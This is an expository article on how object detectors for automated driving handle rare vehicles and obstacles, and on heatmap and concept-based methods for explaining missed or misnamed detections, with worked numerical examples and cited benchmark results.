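CODA, Li and colleagues' collection of hazardous and unfamiliar objects, tests detectors mostly on objects they have no class for. Its largest source was a million road scenes from China. A program grouped the LiDAR points into objects, then removed anything in the background and anything an existing detector recognised as a common object. People checked what was left and kept 1,057 scenes, about one in a thousand. They picked another 443 scenes by hand from German and Singaporean recordings.

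Li and colleagues measured average recall, which is recall averaged over the ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They ignored the class name when deciding whether a box was correct. RetinaNet, which did best, had an average recall of 40.4 on images from BDD100K, the dataset it was trained on, but only 12.8 on CODA.

That number makes detectors look worse at finding unusual vehicles than they are. Most of the objects in CODA are traffic cones, barriers and similar things, not vehicles. The selection program had also removed many of the objects that a detector could find, and average recall requires accurate boxes. For unusual members of common classes, such as an oddly shaped truck or a strange-looking cyclist, the same RetinaNet found 58% at an IoU of 0.5. It missed the other 42%, but these detectors date from 2022 or earlier.

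*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) separates new kinds of object from changes in how a scene looks. On the paper's own benchmark, its methods score above 99% in nearly all cases at distinguishing changed scenes from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 50%. Detecting a changed scene could warn a car to slow down, but it does not locate an unfamiliar vehicle.

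### Finding the odd vehicles within a class

A fleet records far more traffic than people can label. Jiang and colleagues used their rareness score, −log p(x), to choose which objects to send to annotators.

For each object the detector finds, their program cuts out the matching part of the detector's internal feature map and compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, x. A second network, called a normalizing flow, converts x into another list, z. The flow learns a conversion that can run in both directions and makes the z values of all the training vehicles follow a bell curve. The density of x is then

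log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The flow's log density at x is the sum of two terms. The first is high near the middle of the bell curve, where common vehicles tend to land. The second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around x. The objects with the lowest density included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp, a motorcycle underneath a trailer, and some boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly.

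The simpler method of choosing the objects a detector is least sure about picks up many that are hidden or far away. More labels don't help much with those, because the sensor recorded too little. To separate rare objects from hard ones, Jiang and colleagues also trained five copies of the detector and looked for objects on which the copies disagreed, keeping only those within 50 metres and with more than 200 LiDAR points.

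In the main experiment, the detector started with labels for 10% of the recordings. Each method then chose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining, for people to label. A track is one object followed through a recording. Large vehicles, those over seven metres, made up 2.6% of the tracks chosen at random, 13.7% of those chosen by disagreement alone, 30.6% of those chosen by density, and 31.9% of those chosen by density with the filter for hard objects.

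A separate program labelled all the other tracks. With these automatic labels but no chosen tracks, the detector's AP for large vehicles was 43.6. Adding the chosen tracks, which were 3% of the remaining tracks, raised it by 31%, to about 57. With 6%, it reached 60.6, slightly above the 60.2 of a detector trained on human labels for everything.

This is a large gain for a small amount of labelling, though some of it comes from the strong automatic labeller. Large vehicles are also only a stand-in for rare ones, and choosing the biggest predicted boxes improved detection of large vehicles too. That simpler method did worse overall, which suggests that the density score also finds other kinds of unusual vehicle.

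### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. Class-agnostic detectors output boxes without class names, and the easiest way to build one is to keep only the first stage of a two-stage detector. Li and colleagues tried this on CODA, where the full Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K had an average recall of 10.7 and its first stage alone had 10.6. The first stage had learned what counts as an object from the same labels, so removing the class names did not help it find unfamiliar objects.

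Grouping LiDAR points needs no labels. CODA's selection program draws a line between the points hit by two neighbouring laser pulses, and joins the points if the angle between this line and the longer beam exceeds a threshold. The angle is usually large when both points are on the same surface. It is small when one point is on a car and the other is on a wall far behind it, because the line then runs almost along the beam.

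Li and colleagues tested the whole selection program on the German part of CODA, which they had chosen without using the program. At an IoU of 0.5, the program found 45% of the large objects, compared with 8% for Faster R-CNN. They did not report false alarms, which matter a great deal if the car brakes for every group of points.

An occupancy grid does not need boxes either. It divides the space around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each contains something. A laser pulse that returns from 30 metres away is evidence that the cell there is occupied and that the cells between it and the car are free. Each independent measurement multiplies the odds that a cell is occupied. If a cell starts at even odds and one pulse raises them to 7 to 3 (70%), three such pulses raise them to 343 to 27 (93%).

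Such a grid can represent an overturned truck or an excavator's arm without training examples of either. It works less well for thin objects that return few pulses, so distant bicycles remain a problem. Some newer systems use a neural network to fill the grid from camera images. These can cover more space, but the network learns from recorded traffic, so it may also fail on shapes that are rare in the recordings.

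Occupied cells alone leave out information that would be useful to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. They don't distinguish a motorcycle waiting to pull out from a rubbish bin. Some grids also estimate how each cell is moving, which helps with a motorcycle already in motion. But unless the object is identified as a motorcycle, the planner can't account for its ability to accelerate quickly or pass between two lanes of cars, or for the person sitting on it.

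Running a detector and a grid together is a reasonable compromise between treating every unknown object as a possible motorcycle and treating them all as stationary. The first would make the car brake too often, and the second would repeat one of the errors in Tempe, where the software had Herzberg's position but predicted her path badly. With both running, the grid can still make the car brake if the detector misses a motorcycle stopped in the lane. But if the detector misses one waiting in a side street, the car will probably treat it like any parked object until it moves.

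## How can one see which parts of an image a detector used?

A heatmap is an image overlay that marks the regions that influenced a particular output. When a detector misses a motorcycle, a heatmap can help show whether the network scored the motorcycle too low or never learned to recognise it, which the detector's list of boxes doesn't show.

Researchers make heatmaps mainly by covering parts of the image, by computing gradients, or by dividing an output score among the network's inputs. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) sorts the methods for detectors in much the same way but adds a group based on graphs.

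### Each box needs its own explanation

An image classifier gives one list of class scores for the whole image, so a heatmap can explain one number, such as the score for "motorcycle". A detector outputs many boxes, each with its own class scores and four coordinates, and the evidence for the class can differ from the evidence for the position. A headlight may be enough to identify a motorcycle, but placing the back edge of the box depends on the rear wheel. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) therefore makes five maps per box, one for the class and one for each coordinate, so an image with 20 boxes would have 100 maps.

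When part of an image is covered, a detector may return a slightly shifted box, or several, and the explanation method also has to match one of them to the original. A classifier avoids this problem because it still returns a score for "motorcycle" that can be compared with the original one. *PhaseWin* (2026) lists confidence scoring and post-processing as further complications. For example, post-processing can remove a motorcycle's box as a duplicate because a neighbouring box now outranks it, even though the motorcycle score hasn't changed.

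### Covering parts of the image

Masking methods cover random parts of an image, run the model again and record how the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a version for classifiers. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extended it to detectors as D-RISE.

D-RISE starts with a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, and keeps each cell visible with a probability of 0.5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges, and shifts it by a random amount so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. This produces one mask, and D-RISE typically uses 5,000.

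The box to explain is called the target, t. For each masked image, the detector produces a new set of candidate boxes, and D-RISE computes how similar each candidate j is to the target:

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j

The first factor is the overlap between the two boxes. The second is the cosine of the angle between their lists of class scores, P, which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions. The third is objectness, a score that some detectors give for the presence of an object of any class. D-RISE leaves out this factor if the detector doesn't give an objectness score. Because the factors are multiplied, the similarity is low if any one of them is low.

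The most similar candidate determines the weight of the mask, w_i. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the masks:

H = Σ w_i M_i

where M_i is 1 where mask i leaves the image visible and 0 where it covers it.

Here is an invented example with four masks over a motorcycle:

| Mask | Visible parts | Overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front wheel, rider | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
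| 2 | Front wheel, road | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Rear wheel, rider | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Rear wheel, road | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The score for each part of the image is the sum of the weights of the masks that show it. The front wheel scores 0.90, the rider 0.72, the road 0.42 and the rear wheel 0.24. The detection seems to depend mostly on the front wheel and the rider.

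The road scores higher than the rear wheel only by chance, because mask 2 shows the road together with the front wheel and no mask shows both wheels. With thousands of random masks, every part appears with every other part about equally often, and these chance effects average out. A part that makes no difference then scores near the map's average, not zero. A part that scores well below the average made the target harder to detect when that part was visible.

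D-RISE doesn't need the network's weights, so it works with any detector that someone can run. It works best with the full list of candidate boxes and all their class scores, which a finished product may not provide. It is also slow. On a data-centre graphics card, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, although one set of runs is enough to explain every box in the image.

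The coarse grid can't show which part of a distant vehicle the detector used. On a nuScenes image of 1,600 by 900 pixels, each cell measures 100 by 56 pixels, so a distant motorcycle fits inside one cell and the map can show only that the detector used the motorcycle. A finer grid needs more masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues got more speckled maps with a grid of 30 by 30 cells.

The class factor has a weakness too, because the cosine ignores how high the scores are. Scores of 0.6 for "motorcycle" and 0.3 for "bicycle" give the same cosine as 0.06 and 0.03. In a detector without an objectness score, such as YOLO26, covering the front wheel could cut the motorcycle score to a tenth without changing the weight of the mask. If there is only one class, the cosine is always 1. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, tested D-RISE on images of crowds labelled only with people. The brightest point of the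 map fell inside the right person's box in 1.5% of cases, compared with 82.6% on COCO. They attribute the poor result to the lack of information in the class scores. Replacing the cosine with the score of the target class would probably help.

The maps of Petsiuk and colleagues show that detectors often use parts of the image outside the object's bounding box. A detector trained on COCO used the tap to find a sink and the poles to find skis. Averaging the maps over all detections of a class shows which parts the detector generally relies on. For people, the upper body mattered most. The same average could show whether a detector relies on the rider to find a motorcycle, which would matter if it has to find parked motorcycles as well as moving ones.

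### From Grad-CAM to ODAM

Gradient methods need one backward calculation through the network instead of thousands of runs. They use the network's feature maps, grids of numbers that an intermediate layer computes from the image. Each feature map k responds to some pattern, and A_k(i, j) is its value at location (i, j).

The best-known gradient method is Grad-CAM, which was designed for classifiers. It gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient of the class score Y:

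w_k = average over all (i, j) of ∂Y/∂A_k(i, j)

The heatmap adds up the weighted feature maps and usually sets negative values to zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j))

Because a feature map has the same weight everywhere, two motorcycles with similar features light up equally, even if the map is supposed to explain only one of them. ODAM, the method of Zhao and Chan, keeps a separate weight for every location:

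w_k(i, j) = smoothed ∂Y/∂A_k(i, j)

Suppose a feature map for wheels has a value of 5 at each of two motorcycles. The gradient of the first motorcycle's score is 0.8 at the first motorcycle and 0 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over locations, which gives 0.4 if we count only these two, so both motorcycles get a heat of 2. ODAM gives the first a heat of 4 and the second 0.

Zhao and Chan measured what share of the heat on objects fell on the wrong objects. On COCO, the share was 73% for Grad-CAM, 66% for D-RISE and 20% for ODAM. In crowds, where people overlap, ODAM's share rose to 57%, but this overstates the problem because it includes heat anywhere in another person's box.

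ODAM can make a heat map for any number the network computes, including the four box coordinates. The class maps were brightest near the middle of an object, and the coordinate maps covered the whole object. *Explaining YOLO* (2022) applied Grad-CAM to single boxes from an older YOLO detector and explained the objectness and class scores separately, since either can lower the final confidence.

ODAM needs about 2 milliseconds per box, while Zhao and Chan needed about three minutes per image for D-RISE with the same detector. Not all gradient methods are as fast as ODAM. Padmanabhan and colleagues follow the gradient back to the pixels, which gives noisy maps, so they average the maps over many copies of the image with slight random noise added. They warn in their demonstration program that this can take up to ten minutes. All gradient methods need access to the network's internals, so an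 outside researcher can't use them on a carmaker's detector without the carmaker's help.

The maps can also stop non-maximum suppression from deleting correct boxes that overlap. Zhao and Chan trained a detector to give different objects more distinct heatmaps, then kept overlapping boxes whose maps were clearly different. In crowds of people, recall rose from 93.2% to 95.5%, and the time per image rose from 0.11 to 0.18 seconds.

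### Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with one output, such as the motorcycle score, and divides it among the units of the layer below. Each of those units divides its share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer, a principle that *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) calls conservation.

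The basic rule is that a unit's share depends on how much it contributed. If unit i has activation a_i and its connection to unit j in the next layer has weight w_ij, its contribution is z_ij = a_i w_ij, and its relevance is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_h z_hj) R_j

where h runs over all the units that feed into j.

Suppose the motorcycle score is 6, and three units contribute 3, 2 and 1 to it, which are also their relevances. If the first unit gets three quarters of its input from a wheel unit and one quarter from a kerb unit, it passes 2.25 of its relevance to the wheel unit and 0.75 to the kerb unit.

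When contributions have opposite signs, the rule can turn a small relevance score into large values that nearly cancel. For example, if a unit has relevance 2 and its inputs contribute 5 and −4, the rule passes back 10 and −8. One remedy is to treat positive and negative contributions separately. The positive ones share α times the relevance and the negative ones β times the relevance, with α + β = 1 so that the total still equals the unit's relevance. With α = 2 and β = −1, the two inputs get 4 and −2.

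The starting number can also be a box coordinate. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) cites this as a reason to choose relevance propagation over Grad-CAM, though ODAM has since removed that advantage for detectors. The same paper groups images by the relevance of units inside the network. For rare vehicles, this could let an engineer look for a common cause in a group of failures instead of inspecting them one at a time.

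Relevance propagation needs little compute but takes work to set up, since every type of layer needs its own rule. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that the rules in a version for SSD, an older single-stage detector, apply only to SSD.

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | Ability to run the detector and read its candidates | Thousands of runs per image |
| ODAM | Weights and gradients | One backward pass per output explained |
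| Relevance propagation | Weights, and a rule for every type of layer | One backward pass per output explained |

### Explaining an object the detector missed

When a detector misses a motorcycle, there is no output box to explain, but D-RISE can use the labelled box from the test data as its target. The target's objectness is set to 1, and its class scores are set to 1 for "motorcycle" and 0 for everything else. The rest of the procedure is the same, and the map shows which regions make some candidate detection more like the missing one.

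Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the straps were highlighted. They argue that in such a case the network has found useful features and the failure probably occurred later, for example when the program removed duplicate detections. If nothing relevant is highlighted, the network may never have learned the features it needs. For a missed motorcycle, regions well below the average are just as informative. If covering a parked car raises the similarity, the car was probably making the motorcycle harder to detect.

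Petsiuk and colleagues thought that gradient methods couldn't explain misses, because there is no output to start from. But a detector computes scores for thousands of candidates that never reach the final list. Padmanabhan and colleagues choose the candidate closest to the labelled box and explain its class score. (ODAM's formula sets negative values to zero, so anyone using it for a miss should probably leave that step out, or the map will hide whatever lowered the score.)

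Padmanabhan and colleagues' examples include two missed motorcycles. In the first, the detector EfficientDet-D0 gave the motorcycle a score of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5, and the map highlighted the tank, the right throttle and other surfaces. In the second, the detector SSD classified the closest box as background, with "motorcycle" as its second choice, and the map covered the whole motorcycle, the rider and the edges of a lane divider. They suggest that the rider hid too much of the motorcycle, but this is a guess from one image.

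If the maps are faithful, both networks had some evidence of a motorcycle but not enough to report it. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) reports a similar pattern for traffic signs. When a sign detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still responded at some locations, including the sign's. The paper presents a second network trained to find missed signs from those responses.

Engineers can also find the stage at which an object was lost without making a heatmap. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, start from the labelled box and check the candidates in order:

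1. If any adjusted candidate box overlaps the object by an IoU of at least 0.5 and scores at least 0.3 for the right class, the program must have removed it as a duplicate.
2. If such a box scores at least 0.3 only for a wrong class, the classifier confused two classes.
3. If such a box exists but scores below 0.3 for every class, the classifier treated the object as background.
4. If no adjusted box overlaps enough but an original candidate did, the adjustment moved the box away.
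5. Otherwise, no candidate covered the object.

They applied this test to two detectors on COCO and on ExDark, a set of photographs in low light that includes bicycles and motorcycles. The table shows where the detectors lost the objects, as a share of all failures:

| Stage | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
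| Adjustment moved the box away | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Scored as another class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Correct box removed as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

In all four columns, most of the missed objects had a well-placed candidate that the classifier scored as background. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' LVIS experiments, where the detector found many rare objects but failed to classify them. Objects seen from unusual angles were instead missed mostly because of confusion between classes, which Miller and colleagues attribute to a lack of training images from those angles.

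These percentages cover all classes together and include both misnamed objects and true misses. The detectors are also old designs, and the test would need changes to work for transformers. But the test requires only labels and a list of candidates, so it would be easy to run separately for motorcycles, construction vehicles and ambulances. The results would show which misses are worth explaining with a heatmap.

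Newer methods search directly for the image regions that a detection depends on. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) divides the image into regions and repeatedly picks the one that most helps the detector recover the target. The paper tests this on objects missed by Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in text, including rare classes from the LVIS dataset. The resulting maps suggested that similar objects nearby caused some misses and that the surroundings, such as a corkboard behind the object, caused others.

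The search is slow because choosing one region after another from 100 takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 trials. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) reports that this requires 10,100 runs of the model, or two per trial, and presents a faster search that needs about 2,160 and gives similar results. Grad-CAM and ODAM did poorly on the same missed objects, probably because gradients describe the effect of small changes and recovering a missed object may take a large one. By the paper's measure, the faster search explained only 44% of the missed COCO objects.

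Misnamed vehicles are easier to examine than missed ones because there is a box to start from. If a detector labels an ambulance "car", an engineer can make one map with "car" as the target class and another with "ambulance", then subtract the second from the first to see which regions favoured the wrong label. Sometimes a combination of regions causes the error. In an example from *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024), a detector labelled a horse as a bird, and the paper's method traced the error to the horse's body together with a tree outside the box.

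### Attention maps

Transformers compute something that already looks like a heatmap. They divide the image into patches, and an operation called attention determines how much information to take from each. Each patch j has a list of numbers called a key, k_j, and whatever is collecting the information has a list called a query, q. The attention weights are

softmax(q · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the lists, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. If d is 4 and the products q · k_j for three patches are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The transformer then averages a third set of lists, the values, using these weights.

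In detectors of the DETR family, each query can become one box, so its attention weights form a map for that box with almost no extra computation. *EIVE* (2026) selects the query most relevant to an object in the last layer, traces it back through earlier layers, and combines their attention into one map. It also trains the detector to concentrate its attention, which improved detection. On COCO, ExDark and Cityscapes, its maps were about as good as, or better than, those from methods applied after detection.

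Attention maps have two drawbacks for studying misses. The weights show where a query collected information but not whether that information raised or lowered the motorcycle score, and Padmanabhan and colleagues cite studies that question whether attention explains a model's output at all. If no query corresponds to the missed motorcycle, there may also be no map to examine.

Attention can be combined with relevance propagation. For the vision transformer in their study of nuScenes, Katare and colleagues give the rule

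R_j = Σ_i A_ij R_i

where A_ij is the attention weight between patch j and patch i, and R_i is the relevance of patch i in the next layer. A patch gets a large share if patches that mattered later took a lot of information from it. Katare and colleagues propose using such maps to choose new training images. If a model often overlooks people at night, for example, they would add or brighten images of that kind.

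### What single units respond to

A heatmap explains one output for one image. To find out whether a network has learned a class at all, researchers can examine how individual units (also called neurons) respond to many images of it. Katare and colleagues use two scores. The first is sensitivity, which measures how much the activation a of a unit changes when an input feature x changes slightly:

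sensitivity = ∂a/∂x

The second is selectivity, where a_c is the unit's activation for one class and a_avg is its average activation for all classes:

selectivity = (a_c − a_avg) / max(a_c, a_avg)

A selectivity of 0 means that the unit responds to the class as much as to others, and a negative value means that it responds less. If a unit's activation is 5 for motorcycles and 1 on average, its selectivity for motorcycles is (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8.

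In ResNet18, average sensitivity was 0.78 for pedestrians, 0.70 for motorcycles and 0.65 for bicycles. The order was the same for selectivity and detection. SqueezeNet had slightly higher scores in the same order.

Selectivity depends heavily on how one computes the average. Suppose there are 40 cars for every motorcycle and the average includes every object. A unit that responds only to motorcycles has a selectivity of 1 − 1/41, or 0.98, while an equally specialised car unit has 1 − 40/41, or 0.02. Averaging within each class first, so that each class counts equally, removes this distortion. But with three classes and no negative activations, selectivity can't exceed 0.67. Several of the published values are higher, so their average probably covers more classes or weights them differently.

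With a properly balanced average, the scores could help distinguish the two problems from the start of this section. If hardly any units respond selectively to motorcycles, the network may lack features for them. If many do and the detector still misses motorcycles, the fault is more likely in the last layer or the threshold. Katare and colleagues also suggest tracking the scores during training, since an early plateau for a scarce class would be a sign the network has stopped learning about it. Still, low selectivity is only weak evidence of missing features, because a network can recognise a class from a combination of units that are not individually selective.

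### Detectors that produce their own maps

Some recent detectors have an explanation built in. Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, modified YOLOv8, an earlier relative of YOLO26, so that it classifies by comparison with a prototype, a list of numbers that represents a typical member of a class. At each location, the network computes a list of features z and compares it with the prototype p_k of every class k:

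score = σ(z · p_k + b_k)

Here σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and b_k is a constant for each class. PIEDet has a separate set of prototypes for each of its three grids, so a small motorcycle and a large one can have different prototypes. Averaging the scores for "motorcycle" over the three grids gives the heatmap without masks or gradients.

Producing the explanation doesn't make PIEDet less accurate. On ExDark, its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 69.1, compared with 64.4 for YOLOv8. Its AP was also higher for bicycles (74.1 compared with 71.8) and motorcycles (64.2 compared with 61.9), though brightening the images before running YOLOv8 gave an even higher AP for bicycles (78.5). In ordinary light, on VOC2012, PIEDet's mAP was 66.3, compared with 62.3 for YOLOv8. PIEDet is also slightly faster, at 137 images per second compared with 133.

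Making and testing the maps for ExDark took 1,314 seconds with PIEDet, 2,044 with ODAM and 38,769 with D-RISE. PIEDet can process the 1,467 test images in about 11 seconds, so most of its time must have gone into other work. PIEDet and ODAM differ more clearly in memory use, at 1.0 and 9.4 gigabytes respectively.

Two features of the design might help scarce classes. First, all prototypes in the score have the same length, whereas in the LVIS detector that Li and colleagues studied, the last-layer weights for the scarcest classes had shrunk almost to zero. Second, training penalises prototypes that point in similar directions, which should counter the merging of small classes that Fang and colleagues described. Xiang and colleagues did not test either effect on a long-tailed dataset.

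PIEDet makes one map per class, so two motorcycles in the same image share a map. It also rescales each map so that its brightest point is 1. A missed motorcycle can therefore look bright even if its score was only 0.05, so an engineer investigating the miss should look at the scores from before the rescaling. Comparing z · p_k with b_k would then show whether the motorcycle didn't match its prototype, or matched it well but scored low because of a low class constant.

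## Do these explanations show the real cause of a miss?

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on the detector. An edge filter brightens every outline in an image, so its output can clearly show a motorcycle, and an engineer could easily mistake the result for an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the image, changing the network, or comparing the heatmap with one made without the network.

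Even a faithful heatmap explains only how the trained network computed a score. Fixing the detector usually also requires knowing what in the training data made the network work that way.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test removes the heatmap's hottest pixels first and reruns the model after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a faithful heatmap should make the score rise quickly. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) blacks out the hottest 10% of the image, then 20%, up to 90%, and summarises the results by the area under the score curve.

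Suppose a detector gives a motorcycle a score of 0.80. Deleting the 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels ranked highest by a heatmap lowers the score to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.15. Deleting the same shares of pixels at random lowers it to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, an average of 0.70. The heatmap therefore highlights pixels that matter to the score.

A black patch on a road is itself unusual, so the score may fall because of the patch. Elisha and colleagues tried several other fills on image classifiers, including blur and noise, and saw the same trends. But in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), one group of heatmaps switched between better and worse than random when the fill changed from blur to the average colour.

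Deletion tests are also hard to use on misses. If the missed motorcycle scores only 0.05, the score can barely fall. A better test is to cover the regions that supposedly lowered the score and see whether it rises.

For misnamed vehicles, Elisha and colleagues offer a measure that compares two classes. Say a model labels an ambulance "car". One makes a map of the regions that favoured "car" over "ambulance", removes the hottest share α of them to get the image x_α, and computes

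f_ambulance(x_α) − f_car(x_α)

where f is the model's score for each class. The area under this curve is large if removing those regions shifts the answer towards "ambulance". An ordinary deletion test would look only at the car score, which could fall for reasons that have nothing to do with telling the two apart.

### Comparing heatmaps with a centred blob

The strictest recent controls come from a different task. Kuturin and colleagues trained a network to distinguish real photographs in online shop reviews from AI-generated ones, then tested 17 maps meant to show which parts of an image it had used. Two of the maps were controls that ignore the network: a blob in the middle of the image and a map of the image's edges. A third control, random noise, was the baseline. A map passed the deletion test only if the 95% confidence interval for its margin over random noise lay above zero.

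The table shows some results for 200 real photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place. The overlap column measures, from 0 to 1, how well each map matches the region the tool was asked to edit.

| Map | Advantage over random in the deletion test | Overlap with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one patch at a time | 0.176 (passes) | 0.256 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.159 (passes) | 0.360 |
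| LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | 0.025 (fails) | 0.164 |
| Centred blob | 0.037 (fails) | 0.462 |
| Edges | 0.015 (fails) | 0.380 |
| Random | 0 | 0.170 |

Twelve of the 17 maps passed on these photographs, and eight passed on 60 fully generated images. No Grad-CAM variant passed on either set. The centred blob matched the edited region better than most real explanations because people tend to edit things near the middle of an image.

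A popular way to test heatmaps for detectors, used by Zhao and Chan among others, is to check whether the brightest point falls inside the object's box. A high score on this test doesn't show that the heatmap explains the detection, because a blob drawn in the middle of each detected box would score 100% without using any information about how the detector found the object.

The results also depended on the network. On an earlier version that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one. That version gave nearly the same low output for every image, so deleting parts of an image hardly changed the output. Heatmaps of missed vehicles could have the same problem.

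The methods may rank differently when applied to object detectors. Grad-CAM probably works better for a motorcycle, which is in one place, than for signs of AI generation, which can be spread over a whole photograph. Kuturin and colleagues stress that beating a random map is only a minimum requirement for a faithful explanation.

### Randomising the detector's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing a heatmap method by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and making the heatmap again. The randomised network has learned nothing about motorcycles, so if its map looks like the original, the method can't be showing what the trained network learned. A second test compares heatmaps from a network trained on correct labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels. Some existing methods gave maps that depended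 on neither the network nor the labels, much like the output of an edge filter.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran both tests on detectors. For the first, they randomised the weights of three COCO-trained detectors in stages, starting from the last layer. They produced saliency maps with two gradient methods, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without smoothing. They judged the maps by eye on six points, such as whether the randomised network's map still traced edges or still picked out only the target object. A method that did well on all six scored 7.

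| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Smoothing made no difference to the scores. SSD lost points because its maps still traced edges after randomisation. With guided backpropagation, Faster R-CNN's maps had a checkerboard pattern that came from the network's structure, not from anything it had learned. A method that works on one detector can therefore fail on another. Results also varied between classes, so an engineer studying motorcycles should repeat the check on motorcycles.

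The evidence is limited. The scores come from 15 detections, and Padmanabhan and colleagues say in one place that every method passed and in another that Faster R-CNN failed. They ran the shuffled-label test only on SSD, using images of marine debris, and all the methods passed. They did not test D-RISE or ODAM.

Failing such a test may not mean the method is flawed, either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the original failures came from the choice of test images. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one might both highlight it, for different reasons. In their version of the test, each image contained several objects or parts of objects, and guided backpropagation passed.

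### Which feature is in the hot region?

A heatmap shows which part of the image the network responded to, but not which feature of that part. Heat on a motorcycle's front wheel could mean that the network responded to a round shape, to spokes, or to a dark patch touching the road. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) try to identify the feature as well in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*.

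These explanations treat each feature map in a layer as one concept. They use relevance propagation, but follow only one feature map at a time by setting the relevance of the others to zero. For example, if three feature maps contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a motorcycle score of 6, one can trace just the 2 back to the pixels it came from. To find out what that feature map responds to, one collects the images in which it contributed most. If they all show spokes, "spokes" is a reasonable name for the concept.

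The method also measures how much a detector relies on an object's surroundings. The context score of a concept is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box, averaged over many detections:

C = positive relevance outside the box / all positive relevance

A concept with 7 of its 10 units of relevance outside the box has a context score of 0.7. To check this score, Dreyer and colleagues disturbed image backgrounds with noise and colour and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. The correlation between this change and the context score was 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6, so the score is a fairly good guide to which concepts depend on the background.

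They also ran a deletion test on concepts, switching off whole feature maps instead of pixels. Switching off the maps with the highest relevance lowered the class score faster than switching off the maps with the strongest activation. A feature map can respond strongly to a horse's rider, for instance, without helping to detect the horse.

However, naming concepts takes a lot of work. In YOLOv6, it took 18% to 27% of a layer's feature maps to account for 80% of the relevance, depending on the propagation rule. For a layer with 512 feature maps, that means inspecting roughly 90 to 140 concepts. Names can also be misleading. For example, one feature map responded to the water around boats, the feathers of birds and the blankets on beds.

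### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

A sparse autoencoder is a newer way to find concepts. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's list of numbers x as another list z, usually longer and with most entries zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original:

x ≈ Dz

Each column of the matrix D is a pattern, and each entry of z is the strength of the corresponding pattern. Ordinary units often respond to several unrelated things, but researchers hope that each entry of z responds to only one.

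The driving studies so far have examined planners, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car, and there seem to be no published results for object detectors. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found several entries that responded to a car ahead and varied in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Some of these also influenced the planner's prediction of whether it was obeying traffic lights, probably because a car close ahead often means a junction. When they set three suspicious entries to zero, without retraining, the overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The car stayed on the road more often and caused fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so part of the gain came from driving more cautiously.

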